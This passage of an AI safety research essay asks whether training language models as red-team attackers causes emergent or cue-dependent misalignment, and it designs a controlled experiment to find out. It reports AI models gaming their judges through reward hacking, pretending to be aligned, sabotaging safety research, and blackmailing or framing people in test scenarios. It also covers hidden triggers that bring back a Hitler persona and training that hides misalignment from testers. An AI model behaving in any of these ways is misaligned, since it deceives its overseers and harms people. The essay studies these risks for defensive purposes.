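
*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found some misalignment in the control. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching examples and asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. Another model graded the answers for alignment with human values. The trained models gave almost no misaligned answers when asked plainly. When the researchers wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%, averaged over seven training runs. In one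 example, a model asked for its opinion of women and men replied that women belonged in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note.

GPT-4o barely showed the effect, giving misaligned answers 0.3% of the time under the same note. The result therefore depends on the model, and finding no misalignment in one attacker wouldn't rule it out in another.

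The source of the training answers also mattered. Claude had written the insecure code in the original set, so GPT-4.1 was learning to imitate another model. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with code that GPT-4.1 had written itself, then with bad security advice in place of code. They called training on a model's own answers "on-policy". The third column below gives the rate of misaligned answers to plain questions when the training requests stated no purpose. The fourth gives the rate when the training requests stated a purpose and the test questions contained a matching note.

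| Model and training task | Who wrote the training answers | No purpose stated | Purpose stated, with a matching note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | Another model | 57.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | The model itself | 28.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice | Another model | 56.3% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice | The model itself | 76.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice | Another model | 51.4% | 3.3% |
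| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice | The model itself | 46.4% | 1.3% |

Training a model on its own answers didn't protect it from misalignment if the requests gave no purpose. GPT-4.1 became more misaligned after training on its own bad security advice than after training on another model's. With both a stated purpose and self-written answers, misalignment almost disappeared, even when the test questions repeated the cue. In a second version of the coding experiment, which collected the answers differently, misalignment was 0.05%.

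#### How close this is to attacker training

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning meet both conditions in some sense, because their instructions usually state a purpose and they learn from attacks they wrote themselves. This evidence suggests that such training is fairly unlikely to cause a broad shift towards harmful aims.

The result from Dubiński and colleagues is limited evidence about attackers trained with reinforcement learning, because they tested only supervised training, in which the model imitates a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the previous update produced and uses text that model wrote, so changes can accumulate. By the end of AdvGRPO's training, Qwen3.5-9B was writing attacks that the original model would almost never have written.

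That distance from the starting model may matter. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions and sorted the training answers by how likely the original model was to write them. When the test repeated the training instructions, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the likeliest group and 8.7% after training on a much less likely one. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 2.7% and 15.8%. It isn't clear whether a trained attacker is more like the models trained on likely answers, because it wrote everything it was trained on, or those trained on unlikely answers, because it ended up so far from the starting model.

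The coding experiments also involved far less training than GPT-Red received, using about 6,000 examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which draws on more than a million model responses, found that stopping training early let models learn the insecure-code task without becoming misaligned. But developers have little reason to stop training an attacker while its success rate is still climbing.

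Red-teaming also differs from insecure code in its target, which probably makes harmful behavior outside red-teaming less likely. Insecure code harms the user who asked for help, whereas an attacker sends its messages to another model in a test that its own user set up. The attacker therefore gets no practice at betraying its user, but it gets a lot of practice at deceiving whoever reads its messages, and outside red-teaming that reader is usually a person.

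### When cues from training return

A role-framed system prompt works much like inoculation prompting, in which the trainer tells the model that the undesired act is requested or allowed, so that the model generalises less from it. If the instruction already explains the act, training is less likely to change the model's general character. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the insecure code by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. The resulting models very rarely misbehaved when tested without a system prompt.

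They had still learned the misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily by telling the models that they were evil. Telling them that they wrote insecure code, or that they wrote secure code, also worked to some degree.

Dubiński and colleagues found that even a system prompt calling the model honest or "maximally truth-seeking" could trigger misaligned answers in models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The same system prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning it appears only when the prompt contains certain cues.

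One of their experiments involved role-play, which makes it particularly relevant to attackers. The training data included 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Hitler, and without inoculation the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of tests that used the format of those questions. The researchers then added an instruction to the training prompts to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In most runs, the resulting model almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested without that instruction, but nearly always did when tested with it. An instruction to be funny when role-playing also led some of the models to make the claim, as did an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character.

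An attacker also learns to play a character under a system prompt repeated thousands of times during training. A test without that prompt could find no harmful behaviour, even if the model still misbehaved when a user's request shared a few words with the prompt. People who work near red-teaming are the most likely to trigger this by accident. For example, a researcher might write "I work at an AI safety organisation" before asking for help with a budget, and get an answer shaped by the attacker's training.

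Attackers are at least given a benign purpose. Telling a model "You are evil" makes bad code unsurprising by making the whole assistant bad, while a teaching purpose makes it unsurprising even from a good assistant. That may be why less misalignment remained after training on the teaching examples, particularly when the model had written the answers itself. But a harmless-sounding instruction doesn't always prevent misalignment. In the trivia experiment, the instructions told the model to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when it was given those instructions again, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Under a similar instruction that described the wrong answers as a game, the rate was 2.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15.1% for Qwen3-32B.

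The trivia instructions permitted the models to lie but gave no good reason to, apart from mentioning a game. A red-teaming prompt gives a reason, so it is closer to the teaching control. However, nobody has compared giving permission with giving a reason in attacker training, and developers' prompts vary considerably in how much they explain.

### Attackers that cheat the judge

An attacker may also become misaligned by cheating during training. Suppose the chatbot guarding the number 4817 invents a different number, and a careless judge marks the attack as a success. Training would then reinforce attacks that prompt the chatbot to invent numbers. This is reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing what the trainer intended. The role prompt gives the model a reason to attack the target, but not to fool the judge.

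Anthropic researchers studied the wider effects of this kind of cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Once the models had learned to cheat, they also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues' account of that work, telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable cut the misalignment by 75% to 90%.

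Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found much the same thing in an independent replication at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO for 24 steps on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail, and described some ways to cheat in the system prompt. Their evaluations for misalignment included an automated auditor that held long conversations with the model, a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system, and another where it could frame a colleague at a trading firm.

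Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. Cheating models whose instructions had described cheating as acceptable scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. But Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

These experiments are closer to attacker training than training on insecure code is, because they used reinforcement learning, and Jose and Stastny used the same algorithm as AdvGRPO. How much their results apply to an attacker depends on how much it cheats. OpenAI's attackers exploited ambiguous rules, as with the request for an answer in Chinese, though it's hard to say whether that counts as cheating. OpenAI's checks for invalid attacks should have removed many of the more obvious opportunities to cheat.

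A developer could reduce the remaining risk by changing the prompt so that it also asks the attacker to find and report errors in the judge. Fooling the judge would then be part of the attacker's assigned task, although the developer would have to exclude those attacks from the success rate.

#### Approval taught in advance

Making sure beforehand that the model approves of red-teaming may not be enough to prevent harmful behaviour elsewhere. Jose and Stastny tested a similar idea by training Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debates and more often approved of its own cheating.

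After learning to cheat, the model that had seen the documents was more misaligned than the models that had not. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance that its runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126.

A model's stated approval of a task is therefore poor evidence that training on it will be safe. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they couldn't override the model's existing association between reward hacking and misalignment. In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to ethical views previously unconnected with it did shape how the model behaved after it learned to cheat. Red-teaming may have a weaker association with misalignment than reward hacking does, since much writing about it presents it as respectable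 security work. But jailbreaks have a worse reputation, and an attacker's training consists largely of writing them or something similar.

### Rewarding reasoning without objections

The argument from the teaching control assumes that the model understands the task in light of its stated purpose. That may not hold in AdvGRPO, where Qwen3.5-9B initially treated the red-teaming role as an attempt to override its safety rules. The thinking-trace reward is zero for reasoning that rejects the attack, so training taught the model to stop writing that objection, but not necessarily to treat the purpose as genuine.

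*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think this distinction matters. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, divided into five levels of wrongness. None of the answers were meant to be harmful. They measured the model's beliefs using the probability it gave to each option in a multiple-choice question and a simple classifier that predicts truth or falsehood from the model's internal activity.

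The less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became from training on them. With mathematics answers, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% for the mildest errors to over 60% for the worst. The trained model gave wrong answers in free text but still assigned more probability to the correct ones in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this conflict between what a model states and what it believes causes the misalignment.

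The researchers then trained the model on false versions of 12 recent news events, one event at a time. They generated one set of answers with a prompt that told the model to assert the false version and never admit it was false, and another with a prompt that described a coherent world in which the false version was true. They removed both prompts before training on the answers. For 11 of the 12 events, training on the answers from the coherent world caused less misalignment. Safety filters flagged almost none of either set, so a developer who screened the data for harmful content would not have noticed a problem.

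If the same pattern holds for attackers, two models could earn equal rewards for their thinking traces but generalise differently. One might reason that the developer has authorised the test and that the target can't harm anyone. The other might plan the attack without stating its objection. AdvGRPO's rewards for commitment, brevity and faithfulness to the goal don't distinguish between these two models.

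The comparison has limits, because an objection to a task is not a factual belief, and an attacker that claims to be writing a thriller is playing a role its instructions assigned. The link between belief and misalignment is also only a correlation, found across fairly small numbers of facts and training sets. I think the result is a stronger reason to test further than to expect harm.

The content of the reasoning may also matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. Much of that reasoning included an innocent explanation, such as that the user wanted an incorrect answer. Including the reasoning halved the rate of misalignment when the training instructions were present again, from 6.3% to 3.1%. It didn't help with Qwen3-32B, whose rate was 17.0% after training with reasoning and between 15% and 16% in comparable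 runs without it.

A trainer could therefore reward reasoning that correctly states who authorised the test and what its limits are. But the model might learn to write this justification whether or not it was true. To guard against this, the trainer could include some goals with missing or fake authorisation and reward the model for declining them.

Suppressed objections are probably a minor concern for a model that accepted the attacker role from the start, such as Qwen2.5-14B, but they make the teaching control considerably less reassuring for a model that initially refused nearly everything.

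### Whether ordinary training tasks help

Work on emergent misalignment gives some support to OpenAI's choice to mix ordinary tasks into GPT-Red's training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) compared several ways to prevent emergent misalignment while a model learns a narrow harmful task. Adding randomly chosen ordinary helpful answers reduced misalignment only partly and made the model less coherent. Adding examples that are likely under an aligned model and unlikely under a misaligned one worked best overall.

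They also tested a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which AdvGRPO and most other attacker training already includes. The penalty prevented broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour and made it worse at learning harmless tasks unlike what it did before. A model that has learned to attack has evidently overcome the penalty to some extent, so it may also have lost some of the protection. The penalty also applies only to text the model writes in training. If all of that text consists of attacks, the penalty doesn't directly limit changes to the model's ordinary answers.

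Mixing ordinary tasks into the training data does reduce misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it may hide misalignment from a tester instead of preventing it. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, it gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when they asked for answers in a format that resembled the code. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate in that format was still 22.3%.

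Ordinary safety training afterwards can leave a similar gap. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. GPT-Red attacks as an agent with tools, so a few harmless conversations with it would be weak evidence that OpenAI's mixture had worked.

### A test with controls

To find out what attacker training does, a developer could take one ordinary assistant, save a copy, train it to attack, and give both versions the same off-task tests. Any difference might still come from further training of any kind, or from flaws that were there at the start, so the test needs three more training runs for comparison:

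| Starting model | Goals in attacker training | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | Harmful | The overall effect of attacker training |
| Ordinary assistant | Harmless | The effect of learning to manipulate a model when the result hurts nobody |
| Helpful-only version | Harmful | Any shift towards harmful aims in a model with few refusals to lose |
| Helpful-only version | Harmless | How far training of this kind amplifies flaws that were already there |

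The harmless goals should need the same skills as the harmful ones. For example, the attacker might have to get a chatbot to recommend daily exercise or mention a particular colour when its instructions forbid it. The algorithm, number of steps and role prompt should stay the same in all four runs.

The helpful-only runs matter because a helpful-only model can become more misaligned even after harmless training. When Wang and colleagues trained the helpful-only GPT-4o further on some harmless data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% to as much as three times that. If attacker training had produced the same increase, a developer who hadn't trained a control model on harmless data would probably have attributed it to the attacks.

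The effect of the harmful goals is the change after training on them minus the change after training on harmless ones:

$$\Delta=(a_1-a_0)-(c_1-c_0)$$

Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the rates of misaligned answers before and after training on harmful goals, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the corresponding rates for harmless goals. Suppose the helpful-only model's rate rises from 7% to 21% after training on harmful goals and from 7% to 18% after training on harmless ones. The harmful goals then account for 3 of the 14 percentage points in the first increase.

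Each model should be tested under four conditions: no instructions, the ordinary assistant's system prompt, the exact role prompt from training, and a prompt that only resembles the role prompt. The last might mention an AI safety organisation and then ask for help with a budget. The tests should include plainly harmful requests, harmless questions of the kind Betley and colleagues used, and longer tasks with tools that give the model a chance to lie, sabotage something or go beyond its permitted target.

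| Outcome | Without the role prompt | With the role prompt, but no request to attack |
|---|---|---|
| The skill stays in the role | Answers and refuses as before | Answers and refuses as before |
| Refusals weaken generally | Complies with more harmful requests, but answers harmless questions safely | The same |
| Broad shift towards harmful aims | Gives harmful answers to harmless questions | The same, or more often |
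| Shift that depends on cues | Answers and refuses as before | Gives harmful answers to harmless questions |

If the model's refusals weakened only under the role prompt, that would be less serious and perhaps unavoidable, since the prompt is meant to make the model write things it would otherwise decline. Misaligned answers to a harmless question, such as one about a road trip, would be harder to excuse even under that prompt.

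One training run per condition would not be enough. With eight questions asked 100 times each, a model with a true misalignment rate of 0.4% would have about a 4% chance of giving no misaligned answers, since $(1-0.004)^{800}\approx 0.04$. Differences between training runs can be much larger than this sampling error. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on two slightly different selections of the same insecure code and got misalignment rates of 57.7% and 35.8%. Jose and Stastny used four or five runs per condition, and five would be a reasonable minimum here. Testing copies saved throughout training would also show whether any harm appears before or after the attacker becomes useful.

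For attackers that reason before they write, the developer could repeat the first run without the thinking-trace reward. A model like Qwen3.5-9B would rarely attack without that reward, so it might learn nothing. This comparison therefore needs a model that sometimes objects and sometimes complies.

A university group could run the ordinary-assistant half of the test on an open model, since AdvGRPO's attackers needed little computing power. The other half needs a developer that has a helpful-only version, and only OpenAI could run the off-task tests on GPT-Red.
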